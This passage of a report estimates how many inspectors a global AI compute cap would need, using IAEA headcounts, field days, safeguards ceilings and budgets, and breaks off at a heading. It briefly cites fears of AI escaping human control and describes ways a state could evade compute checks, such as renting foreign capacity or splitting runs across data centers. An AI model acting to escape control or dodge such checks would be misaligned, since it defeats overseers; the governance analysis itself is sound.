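# IAEA inspectors and data centers: how large an inspectorate would a global compute cap need?

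## What would a global compute cap ask inspectors to check, and why compare them with the IAEA's?

A compute cap is a proposed limit on the computing power that a company or government may use for artificial intelligence (AI). Several researchers have drafted international agreements based on such a limit, mostly because they fear that very capable AI systems could escape human control or help someone build weapons. Someone would have to check that the parties comply, and the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organization in the United Nations system that checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It does this worldwide with a few hundred inspectors. Whether a body of similar size could police a compute cap depends on what its inspectors would have to check, at how many sites, and how long each check would take.

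### Compute and the chips that supply it

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers from large amounts of data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

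The most powerful AI systems of 2024 took about 10^25 operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At that rate, one H100 would take a little over 300 years to do the work, and ten thousand would take less than twelve days. In practice, ten thousand would take several weeks, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one data center, with fast links between them and heavy power and cooling equipment. Because chip models differ, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

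*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains why compute is easier to monitor and restrict than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but a chip is in one place at a time, and a supplier can refuse to sell it. An inspector can also measure a cluster's capacity. Production is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief warns, however, that a developer could get around checks on chip location by renting capacity in another country.

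Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, note that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability each year from the same number of operations. A fixed cap therefore becomes less strict over time. A cap would also do little to stop algorithms from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined a catalog of past innovations and found that even a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Negotiators might respond by lowering the cap over time, and each reduction would add smaller sites to the inspectors' list.

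### What a cap can limit

A cap can apply to a training run, a site or a country, and inspectors need different evidence for each.

A per-run cap limits the total operations in one training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets such a cap, banning runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for a band of smaller ones. Inspectors could not tell from a chip count whether a developer had complied, because ten thousand H100s running for twelve days perform the same number of operations as one thousand running for about four months. They would have to find out what the chips had done over several months by checking activity logs or training records, or by rerunning part of a declared job to see whether the result matches.

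A per-site cap limits the capacity in one data center, in chips or in operations per second, so checking it is much closer to stocktaking. Wasil and colleagues suggest that each chip could carry a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the operator's declared inventory before adding up the total. But a training run can be spread across several data centers, as Google did with its Gemini 1 and 1.5 models, Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They expect the practice to become easier, and they reckon that a state bent on cheating could still afford to split a run over twenty data centers if that made it 30% more expensive. A per-site cap on its own would encourage such a state to split its runs.

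A per-country cap would limit the total capacity on one state's territory. The proposals give this form less attention, though Wasil and colleagues allow for something similar when they suggest that an agreement might restrict the number and location of large computing facilities as well as their size. To confirm a national total, inspectors need a complete list of sites, because missing one data center makes the total wrong even if they count the rest carefully.

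Most proposals would send inspectors in person. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect location to settle a specific doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding unreported chips. States would declare most of their existing capacity when they joined. The locations they declared would be declared sites, and any they left out would be undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to fail first as the cap comes down, because a small data center looks much like any other building.

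### How the IAEA's safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks on their nuclear material. These checks, called safeguards, begin with a declaration by the state. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the central document as an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a facility, including its type, quantity, exact location, form, and any changes since the last report. The facility does the counting and measuring. IAEA inspectors then visit to check the list against what they find, and they examine numbered seals that would show whether anyone had opened a container since the previous visit. Analysts at headquarters compare the declared quantities with the measured ones, add information from other sources such as trade records and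 news reports, and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

A few hundred people can cover so many countries partly because each state and its operators do most of the work and the inspectors audit it. Krawec attributes the system's reliability to overlap, because a false entry in one stream of information goes unnoticed only if it agrees with all the others.

Under the same arrangement for data centers, operators would file a confidential list of their chips and other hardware, and inspectors would check samples of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) would also borrow the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, to make sure that data centers have no hidden rooms for extra chips. But the analogy suits some caps better than others. Nuclear accounting works because diverted material is missing from where it should be. A chip used in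 a forbidden training run is still in its rack afterward, so the inventory still balances. IAEA-style accounting could police a per-site cap fairly directly and would help with a per-country one. A per-run cap would need both an inventory and evidence of how people have used the chips.

### Why people reach for the IAEA

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes himself as a fan of creating an IAEA for AI. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* reduces the idea to access and credibility. Access means the body would see enough of the chip supply chain to know where the biggest data centers are, much as the IAEA tracks enriched uranium. It could inspect those sites for missing chips, check that nobody was taking a trained model out on a thumb drive, and audit the AI systems there against safety standards. Credibility means nearly all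 governments would trust its staff to be expert and to stick to the facts.

Brundage also thinks that chips are easier to monitor than nuclear technology. There is only one TSMC and only one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the most advanced chip factories depend on, while nine states already have nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose because it compares chip suppliers with states that possess weapons. The argument holds up well for chips still in the factory, but having so few suppliers does little to help inspectors find the millions already sold.

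Keeping track of the ten largest data centers looks feasible to Brundage because each is a multi-billion-dollar investment, but he thinks the top hundred would be much harder and the top thousand harder still. He also worries about speed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time for inspectors to notice and diplomats to react. With AI, he writes, the decisive change might take hours or even minutes, though the most dangerous activities may take months. If it takes only hours or minutes, periodic visits would come too late, and an inspectorate would need people or instruments on site all the time.

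Akash Wasil, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, is more guarded in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024). He grants that the agency provides a clear method for verification and that trusted inspectors supply facts governments could not otherwise agree on, but he has doubts about enforcement. The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It reports to the UN Security Council and its member states, which decide whether to act. In Iran's case, inspections led to sanctions and then to the 2015 deal, from which the United States withdrew in 2018. Wasil sees the same weakness in the body that polices the chemical weapons ban. It found Syria in violation, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked tougher measures. He adds that the IAEA grew out of a danger that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made plain to everyone, while experts still disagree about whether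 and when AI will pose a comparable threat.

Neither Brundage nor Wasil thinks that inspectors would be enough. Brundage's remarks about ten, a hundred or a thousand data centers matter most for estimating the number of inspectors, because the number of sites to inspect largely determines the size of the staff. Wasil's argument implies a limit on what any number of inspectors could achieve, but it doesn't change the estimate.

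In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield treats data center inspections as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the agency was founded. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets.

### Who can inspect a data center today

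As of December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect data centers. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international compute proposals in April as conceptual or in early negotiation, and diplomacy since then has produced appeals but no inspectorate.

On September 23 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Amodei wanted common testing standards and a way to verify what models can do, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). France's foreign minister compared the moment with the dawn of the atomic age. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. A day earlier President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United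 States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). US opposition is a serious obstacle because the United States and China are the main centers of frontier AI development, and a cap without either would leave out much of what it is meant to cover.

At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year and set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he named the two existing UN institutions for AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). They are a forum where every country can discuss AI governance and a scientific panel that gives governments a common body of evidence, and neither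 conducts inspections. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi opposed global control of AI in a July interview (RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026).

### The staffing identity

Any estimate of the inspectorate therefore concerns a body that does not exist, and it has to start from arithmetic. The number of inspectors follows from this identity:

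*inspectors needed = (sites × person-days per site ÷ field days per inspector) + inspectors needed to look for undeclared sites*

"Sites" are the declared data centers that the cap covers. A person-day is one inspector's presence at a site for up to one day, so two inspectors who stay for three days use six. "Person-days per site" is the total for one site over a year, and "field days per inspector" is the number of days a year that one inspector can spend on site, after travel, report writing, training and leave. As an illustration with made-up numbers, if a cap covers 100 sites that each need 50 person-days a year, the total is 5,000 person-days. If each inspector manages 100 field days a year, that is the work of 50 inspectors.

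The IAEA's experience should be a reasonably good guide to field days per inspector, which depend mostly on how an international inspectorate handles flights, visas, training and paperwork. It is only a rough guide to person-days per site, because checking racks of chips is a different task from nuclear inspection. It doesn't help estimate the number of sites, which depends on the wording of the cap and the state of the industry.

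The last term is not part of the multiplication because nobody can schedule visits to places that are not on a list. The number of staff needed to search for those places would depend on how many leads come in, how many justify a visit, and how far the inspectors' rights of entry extend.

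## How many inspectors does the IAEA have, and what does each one deliver?

The IAEA regularly sends about 275 inspectors into the field, each for roughly 50 days a year. The second number is the "field days per inspector" in the staffing identity. Published counts of the agency's inspectors range from about 275 to about 385, and the inspectors rely on cameras, laboratories and several hundred other staff.

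### Why the published headcounts differ

The lower count comes from *Safeguards*, the October 2022 issue of the IAEA's bulletin. According to its foreword, the Department of Safeguards had around 870 staff, including a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly verified material on site. An article in the same issue put the number for 2021 at around 280.

The IAEA also counts designated inspectors, staff members whom a state has accepted for inspections on its territory. It had around 385 of them in 2016. The count can include managers and technical specialists who seldom travel. Press reports have often put the inspectorate at about 350, probably because reporters rounded the number of designated inspectors or repeated an older total.

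The IAEA's inspections total about 14,000 field days a year, or 51 days for each of 275 inspectors but only 36 for each of 385. Planning a new inspectorate around 36 days each would mean hiring 40% more people for the same work. The headcount of 275 is the better one to use because the core group does most of the traveling. If other designated staff contributed some of the days, 51 is slightly too high.

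The 2022 figure appears to be the newest official headcount. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to member states, says that 35% of inspectors are women but gives no total. Tight budgets since 2022 make a large increase unlikely.

### What a day in the field includes

IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear facilities and other locations in 2023, according to Massimo Aparo, who heads the Department of Safeguards, as reported by Nuclear Engineering International. Each inspector's days are counted separately, as in person-days. Field work includes inspections of declared material, checks that a facility matches the design its state has reported, and complementary access, which is the short-notice entry that the Additional Protocol allows.

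Inspection teams usually have two to ten members, depending on the facility. The IAEA says a day may begin with a drive of many hours, followed by about half an hour at the security gate. The inspectors then meet the operator and government representatives, agree on an agenda and start examining the facility's accounting records. In the afternoon they put on protective clothing and work for four to six hours, carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment by hand.

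Inspectors spend some of that time checking cameras and seals. At a spent fuel pond, they stand on a bridge over the water, and one identifies the fuel assemblies through a camera while another checks them against the declaration. They may also wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth to collect dust for a laboratory. In the evening they go over the results with the facility's staff and divide up the report writing.

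The 14,000 days may include travel and rest, although Aparo's wording suggests that inspectors spent them all at a site. In past annual reports, the IAEA has used "calendar days in the field" to include the travel and rest periods that go with a visit. It is therefore safer to treat 51 days as an upper limit on the average inspector's time on site. If travel and rest took up a quarter of the total, the average would be about 38 days. Safeguards agreements use a different unit, the person-day of inspection, which excludes travel and rest.

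### From yearly totals to ratios

In 2024 inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and "locations outside facilities" (places that hold only small amounts of nuclear material), according to the IAEA. The IAEA published the same rounded figures for 2023.

Less information is public for 2025. Australia's June statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), asked the agency to publish its Safeguards Statement for 2025, the annual summary of results. In November, the IAEA showed a video at a symposium with some totals, including nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which reported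 no figure for field days.

The change from "more than" to "nearly" 3,000 could be rounding, though lost access in Iran may also have contributed. After the military attacks of June 2025, Iran let inspectors into almost all the facilities that the attacks had not affected, but in November the IAEA (2025) was still urging it to open the others.

The 2023 total is therefore the latest one available for field days. Combined with the headcount from 2022, it gives the following ratios.

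| Ratio | Calculation | Result | Year of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field days per inspector per year | 14,000 days ÷ 275 inspectors | about 51 | 2023 and 2022 |
| Field days per verification activity | 14,000 days ÷ 3,000 activities | about 4.7 | 2023 |
| Field days per location per year | 14,000 days ÷ 1,300 locations | about 11 | 2023 |
| Locations per inspector | 1,300 locations ÷ 275 inspectors | about 4.7 | 2023 and 2022 |
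| Department staff per inspector | 870 staff ÷ 275 inspectors | about 3.2 | 2022 |

Combining figures from different years changes the first result only slightly. In 2021, the one year for which the IAEA published both numbers together, around 280 inspectors spent over 14,600 days in the field, or about 52 days each. The inputs are rounded, though, and most are minimums ("over 14,000", "more than 3,000"). If the inspectorate has since grown to 300 while the days stayed level, the average has fallen to 47.

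Fifty-one days is less than a quarter of a working year of about 220 days. Inspectors also have to prepare trips, review camera footage, write reports and keep up their training. Legal limits on inspection time further reduce the total.

An activity that takes 4.7 field days might be a visit of a little over two days by a team of two, or one day by a team of five. The average location receives about 2.3 activities a year. The ratio of 4.7 locations per inspector measures workload, since inspectors work in teams and nobody is personally responsible for four or five plants.

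Inspection time varies widely around the average of 11 days per location. The department estimates how long a state would need to obtain enough material for a weapon by each possible route. It then schedules more frequent and intensive checks where the route is quick or the material is sensitive, as at plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from spent fuel. At the low end of inspection effort, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in mid-2025 had a small quantities protocol in operation, a simplified arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. An estimate that gave every data center 11 days a year would therefore use a figure that few nuclear sites receive.

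### What the inspectors rely on

According to the IAEA, the department's equipment register held about 55,600 items at the end of June 2025, in use at headquarters and in 59 states. They had cost over €259 million. That is about 200 items and €940,000 per regularly deployed inspector, although some of the equipment is for laboratories and offices.

Seals do much to keep visits short. If a coin-sized seal on a container is still intact years later, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again. They verified about 27,900 seals in 2021 and more than 24,000 in 2025. For decades they had to cut off the standard metal seal and take it back to Vienna for examination. They can check the newer type on site by comparing a photograph of it with one taken when they attached it.

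In 2025 the IAEA also had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in place to record what happens between visits. Some of its instruments, including cameras and radiation sensors, transmit their data to headquarters or a regional office, so inspectors do not have to collect it at the facility. This has helped most in Ukraine, where instruments have kept recording at some sites that inspectors have been unable to reach because of the war. Someone still has to review the footage, but software that picks out relevant images has substantially cut the time this takes. By mid-2025 the IAEA had approved the software for use at seven facilities in Canada.

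Without tools comparable to the IAEA's cameras and seals, an inspectorate would need more than the IAEA's 11 days per location, or would have to accept weaker conclusions. The IAEA's figure of 51 days per inspector would still apply, because it mostly reflects how an inspector's year divides between travel and desk work.

Roughly 600 of the department's 870 staff are outside the core group of inspectors. Some are headquarters analysts who check states' declarations using satellite images and other sources. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025. For each state, a group of specialists decides which checks to make and how often, and evaluates what the inspectors bring back. Other staff maintain instruments or run information systems.

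Inspectors also collected nearly 1,000 samples for laboratory analysis in 2025. Some are small quantities of uranium or plutonium, which laboratories analyze to check whether the operator has described the material correctly. Others are dust from the cotton cloths, in which a laboratory can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. The IAEA uses the dust samples to look for activities that a state has not declared.

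External laboratories in member states and at the European Commission analyzed about 80% of the IAEA's environmental samples in 2021. The Commission and 23 states also run programs that supply the department with equipment, research and access to facilities for training. The ratio of 3.2 staff per inspector understates the number of people involved because it leaves out these outside specialists, as well as the national authorities and plant operators who keep the accounts. The ratio a compute inspectorate needed would depend on how much of the analysis governments and operators did for it.

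### Recruiting and training

New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course with ten modules. The IAEA reported that eleven people completed it in the year to June 2025 and another eleven started in March 2025. In the past the agency typically hired 15 to 25 inspectors a year.

At 25 new inspectors a year, a new organization would need eleven years to assemble 275, even if nobody left. At 15 a year, it would need more than eighteen. The IAEA recruits mostly to maintain its existing workforce, so a new organization with enough money could grow faster by running several courses at once. But it would have no experienced inspectors of its own to teach them, and it would be competing with AI companies on pay.

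Inspectors also need places to practice. The department held 78 training sessions for its staff in the year to June 2025, 34 of them outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities in member states. The IAEA depends on those states for the sites and some of the instructors. A compute inspectorate would need similar help from data center operators before it began inspections.

### Budget and unpaid contributions

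*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside €171.4 million a year for nuclear verification, which is 39% of the agency's operational budget. If field days and headcount have not changed much since 2022 and 2023, that is about €620,000 a year per regularly deployed inspector, or about €12,000 per field day.

The three divisions that carry out inspections receive about €68.6 million of this, or 40%. The rest pays for things such as information analysis (about €14 million), instruments, laboratories, information technology and administration. A budget for a new inspectorate that covered only salaries and air fares would therefore omit more than half the cost.

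The inspection divisions' budget is divided unevenly among countries. Work in Iran takes €10.5 million, or about 15%. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) account for about €1.5 million, just over 2%, with another €1.4 million listed as unfunded. They have voluntary offer agreements, under which the IAEA inspects facilities that it selects from a list each state offers. The United States, China and France have the world's largest fleets of nuclear power reactors, so the IAEA would need a much larger staff to inspect them as closely as it does other states. Inspections under a compute cap would need to concentrate on the United States and China, where most of the largest data centers are. In this respect, the IAEA's headcount is too low an estimate of what a compute inspectorate would need.

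For 2026, the IAEA lists €40.2 million of running costs for nuclear verification and €11.1 million of capital spending as unfunded, and it will have to seek voluntary contributions to cover them. The department expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing aging equipment will cost more than the funding it has historically received for this purpose.

Member states have also frozen the regular budget in cash terms. The agency's formula for price increases would have raised it by 3.8% in each of the two years, bringing the verification budget to about €185 million in 2027. Staff costs make up 74% of the operational budget, so a long freeze leaves little to cut except staff.

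Disagreement over how to spend the IAEA's budget makes it harder to increase. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China, told the agency's budget committee in May that the budget should give equal weight to safeguards, safety and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Many of its members rely on the agency for help with medicine, farming and energy, and they do not want inspections to take money from that help. An organization that only inspected data centers would avoid this dispute, but it would have to persuade governments to pay for inspections alone.

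Late payment is a separate problem from the freeze. The EU (2026) told the same committee that the agency had repeatedly run low on cash because payments to its regular budget were late or outstanding. The agency also had difficulty in 2023, but its position improved in 2024 after member states responded. The EU and the Group of 77 both urged members to pay in full and on time, but neither said how much was owed.

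The agency's total revenue fell from €724.1 million in 2024 to €708.2 million in 2025, partly because voluntary contributions dropped by 5.1%. Madden (2026), a safeguards evaluator at the IAEA, reports in *Viewpoint* that Aparo has called the department's working conditions more "financially strained" than ever before.

To cover the gaps, the IAEA's management has proposed enlarging its Working Capital Fund, a cash reserve, to one-twelfth of the regular budget. The fund would then hold about €37 million, enough to cover one month of that budget. EU members support the proposal and expect to negotiate the details in 2027.

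## How much inspection time does a nuclear facility get?

The IAEA spends an average of about 11 field days a year at each location under safeguards, but the number for individual locations ranges from none to several hundred. A safeguards agreement sets a yearly limit on routine inspections based on the type of plant and the material it handles. The IAEA decides how much time to spend within that limit, and it usually spends far less than the maximum.

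### The yearly limits

States without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. The template for these agreements is the IAEA document INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 78 requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and the next two paragraphs set ceilings on them.

The ceilings are set in man-days, an older term for person-days. A man-day covers up to eight hours of access by one inspector, so a two-hour visit uses a whole man-day. A man-year is 300 man-days.

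For many plants the ceiling also depends on the quantity of material in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium, the count depends on enrichment, essentially the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is about 0.7% in natural uranium, 3% to 5% in fuel for most power reactors, and around 90% in weapons material. If the enrichment is 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms at 90% counts as 81 effective kilograms (100 × 0.9 × 0.9), while the same weight at 4% counts as 0.16. Ten tonnes of natural uranium count as one effective kilogram.

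In the formulas below, E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. Throughput means the amount of material the plant would send out in a year at its nominal capacity, so a plant that stands idle for months keeps the same ceiling on inspection time.

| Type of facility | Most routine inspection allowed per year |
|---|---|
| Any facility with up to 5 effective kilograms | one inspection |
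| Reactor or sealed store | one sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days |
| Other plant with plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E man-days, or 1.5 man-years (450 man-days) if that is more |
| Any other plant | one third of a man-year (100 man-days) plus 0.4 × E man-days |

For example, a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, might produce 8,000 kilograms of it a year. E is then 8,000, its square root is about 89.4, and the ceiling is about 2,680 man-days, or nearly nine man-years.

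A fuel plant that handles 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% enrichment has far more material but a much lower ceiling. Its E is 1,000,000 kg × 0.04 × 0.04, or 1,600, so its ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 1,600, or 740 man-days.

Doubling the fuel plant's output would raise its limit by 86%, to 1,380 man-days. Doubling the reprocessing plant's output would raise its limit by only 41%, because that limit grows with the square root of output. The largest plutonium plants are therefore allowed the least inspection time per kilogram. At 8,000 kilograms a year, the limit is about a third of a man-day per kilogram, compared with two at 225 kilograms, the point at which the minimum of 450 man-days stops applying.

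These limits apply only to routine inspections, not to visits that check a plant's design or ad hoc inspections that verify a state's first declaration. If the IAEA finds a state's explanations inadequate, it can seek a special inspection in addition to the routine allowance. The IAEA and the state can change the limits if the agency's Board of Governors finds the change reasonable. A state that thinks inspectors are concentrating too heavily on particular facilities can ask for consultations under paragraph 82.

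### How much of the allowance inspectors use

The IAEA's public totals don't break inspection time down by type of plant. A restricted annual report does, and a law blog has posted one edition, the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). It sorts states into six groups according to their agreements with the IAEA. The groups received a total of 6,665 person-days of inspection.

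The same report gives a total of about 13,140 calendar days in the field, including travel, rest and other kinds of visit. Inspection took up about half of that time. With 269 inspectors at the end of 2019, that is roughly 49 calendar days each, including 25 person-days of inspection.

In the staffing identity, an estimate of calendar days per site should therefore be divided by about 50 days per inspector, and an estimate of person-days of inspection by about 25. Using the wrong divisor would halve or double the answer. A treaty man-year of 300 person-days takes about twelve inspectors to deliver.

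*A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) gives a timeline of a typical reactor inspection, in which the inspector arrives by plane the evening before and leaves the plant at four the next afternoon. This one person-day of inspection takes up parts of two calendar days, not counting the trip home or to the next plant.

The 2019 inspections were spread across types of facility as follows.

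| Type of location | Number | Person-days of inspection | Average per location | Yearly ceiling for one facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | 19 | 1,365 | 72 | at least 100 |
| Reprocessing plants | 11 | 467 | 42 | at least 450 |
| Conversion plants | 17 | 501 | 29 | at least 100 |
| Fuel fabrication plants | 41 | 1,051 | 26 | at least 100 |
| Power reactors | 259 | 1,644 | 6 | 50 |
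| Separate stores | 142 | 803 | 6 | 50 if sealed |
| Research reactors | 150 | 413 | 3 | 50 |
| Other facilities | 78 | 224 | 3 | depends on the material |
| Locations outside facilities | 603 | 197 | 0.3 | usually one inspection |
| All | 1,320 | 6,665 | 5 | |

The ceilings are for facilities under comprehensive agreements that hold more than five effective kilograms, except in the row for locations outside facilities. India, Pakistan and Israel have older agreements with different rules, and the five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements, but these eight countries account for only 38 of the 1,320 locations.

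The 88 plants in the first four rows make up less than 7% of the locations but received just over half of the inspection time. The 603 locations outside facilities, nearly half the list, received 3%. Inspectors carried out no inspections at more than half of the 1,320 locations that year. Hardly any facility therefore received close to the average of five person-days.

The IAEA also stays well below its limits. The ceilings for power reactors in states with comprehensive agreements add up to about 12,000 person-days, almost twice what the agency used at all facilities worldwide. A compute agreement could likewise allow more inspection time than its inspectors would use, so treaty limits would be a poor basis for estimating headcount.

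### Why some plants take longer

Paragraph 81 of INFCIRC/153 lists the factors that should decide how much of the allowance the IAEA uses. They include how well the state keeps its own accounts, how much nuclear trade it has with other states, whether new techniques such as random sampling can save time, and the physical form of the material. Fuel for a power reactor comes in assemblies, which inspectors can count and identify individually. A plant that works with powders or liquids has material in bulk, which inspectors have to weigh, sample and send for analysis, and every measurement has some error.

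The length of a visit varies accordingly. Henriques puts an inspection of a nuclear power plant at four hours if things go smoothly and ten if there are problems. A fuel fabrication plant may take about a week. The most demanding visits are physical inventory verifications, in which inspectors check a plant's whole declared stock. At a large facility this can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or 70 to 140 person-days if all ten stay throughout. One such check could use up to a fifth of the 740 man-days allowed for the fuel plant in the example above, and would take several times the 26 days an average fuel plant received in all of 2019.

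Most facilities have one inventory check and one design check a year, but inspectors may also need to be present for events such as refueling. Chips, like fuel assemblies, are separate items, so an inventory check at a data center should be more like a reactor inspection than a week-long inspection of tanks of solution. However, a large data center may hold a hundred thousand chips, while a big spent fuel pond holds thousands of assemblies.

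### Iran and Japan

In 2019 Iran had 21 facilities under safeguards and Japan had 125. The IAEA spent 1,103 person-days on inspections in Iran and 1,318 in Japan, or about 53 per facility in Iran and 11 in Japan. Together the two countries accounted for more than a third of the IAEA's inspection person-days worldwide.

Iran had 432 inspections averaging two and a half person-days each, while Japan had 279 averaging nearly five. In the group of states that includes Iran, three enrichment plants, apparently the Iranian ones at Natanz and Fordow, received 253 inspections totaling 622 person-days. Each plant averaged about 207 person-days and one or two inspections a week. The other 16 enrichment plants in the world averaged 46 person-days.

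Frequent visits make sense when inspectors need to notice a theft quickly. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran in July 2025 (IAEA, 2025), and it cannot do that with an annual visit, however thorough. Inspectors have been unable to enter some Iranian sites since the attacks of June 2025, so the 2019 figures show what the agency can do with good access, not what it does now.

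The work in Iran took 1,849 calendar days, which is the yearly field time of just under 40 inspectors. The IAEA also lists 1,196 days spent checking Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, which may be in addition to the 1,849. A Bloomberg story by Tirone (2020), *Iran Atomic Inspections Continued at a Record Pace Last Year*, described 269 "monitors and analysts" as focused on Iran, but that was the number of inspectors the agency had worldwide. Using 269 as the number needed to inspect one difficult country would overstate it several times over.

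### The Rokkasho plant

The ceiling of 2,680 man-days for a large reprocessing plant is roughly what would apply to Rokkasho, in northern Japan, once it operates at full capacity. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) gives Rokkasho's design capacity as 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and reports that an earlier German plant got around 300 kilograms of plutonium from 30 tonnes of fuel. The same 1% yield would give Rokkasho 8,000 kilograms a year.

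Nobody knows how many person-days Rokkasho will take in normal operation, because the plant has never operated normally. It was shut down throughout 2019 and was still unfinished in June 2026, when Kansai Electric Power, a Japanese utility, expected it to be completed by the end of March 2027. In 2019, inspectors spent an average of 65 person-days at each of the seven reprocessing plants they visited in states without nuclear weapons, but several of the world's older plants have closed permanently.

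Figures for Japan's government inspectors, who often work alongside the IAEA's, give a rough idea of how much inspection time nuclear facilities need. In 2025 the inspectors spent 717 person-days at three reprocessing facilities and 183 at 58 power reactor facilities, according to *我が国における令和7年（2025年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026), a report by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. That is about three person-days for each reactor facility and 239 for each reprocessing facility, even though one reprocessing plant, Rokkasho, was still under construction and another, at Tokai, was being dismantled.

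For continuous operation, keeping one inspector on site around the clock in three eight-hour shifts would take 1,095 person-days a year. If each inspector does 25 inspection days a year, filling that post would take 44 inspectors. Inspectors who lived near the plant would lose less time to travel, so fewer would be needed. The ceiling for Rokkasho would allow between two and three such posts and equals 40% of the person-days the IAEA used for inspections worldwide in 2019.

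The IAEA has tried to reduce inspection time by building instruments into the plant. Johnson and Ehinger describe systems that measure solutions as they move through the pipes, send the data continuously to inspectors and flag discrepancies. An on-site laboratory also avoids the need to ship samples to Austria. In *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, an interview published by the nuclear recruitment firm Thomas Thor, Shirley Johnson, who worked on the project for the IAEA, said that the central computer system replaces four or five inspectors during full operation. That would save about 1,500 to 1,800 person-days a year if she meant people on site every day, but little more than 100 if she meant staff positions.

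The instruments also took a lot of inspectors' time before the plant could open. The IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987. Its staff identified nearly 100 vessels that mattered for safeguards and helped calibrate them, watching the calibration of the most important ones three times. Johnson and Ehinger call the work slow and demanding. The agency also started on its data software too late, so the operator had to change how it reported its data. Johnson and Ehinger recommend that the operator, the state and the inspectors agree on their measuring systems before construction. Many of the largest data centers already exist, so a compute inspectorate would often have to add instruments afterward, which would take more staff time.

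Japan expects a large increase in inspection work when Rokkasho and a neighboring fuel plant open. In an April 2026 briefing for plant operators, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reported that it had added seven posts for its own inspectors over two years. It also reported that Japan already accounts for more than 20% of the IAEA's inspection person-days. One new plant could therefore noticeably increase the IAEA's workload, even though it would add only one location to a list of more than 1,300.

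### Planning by state

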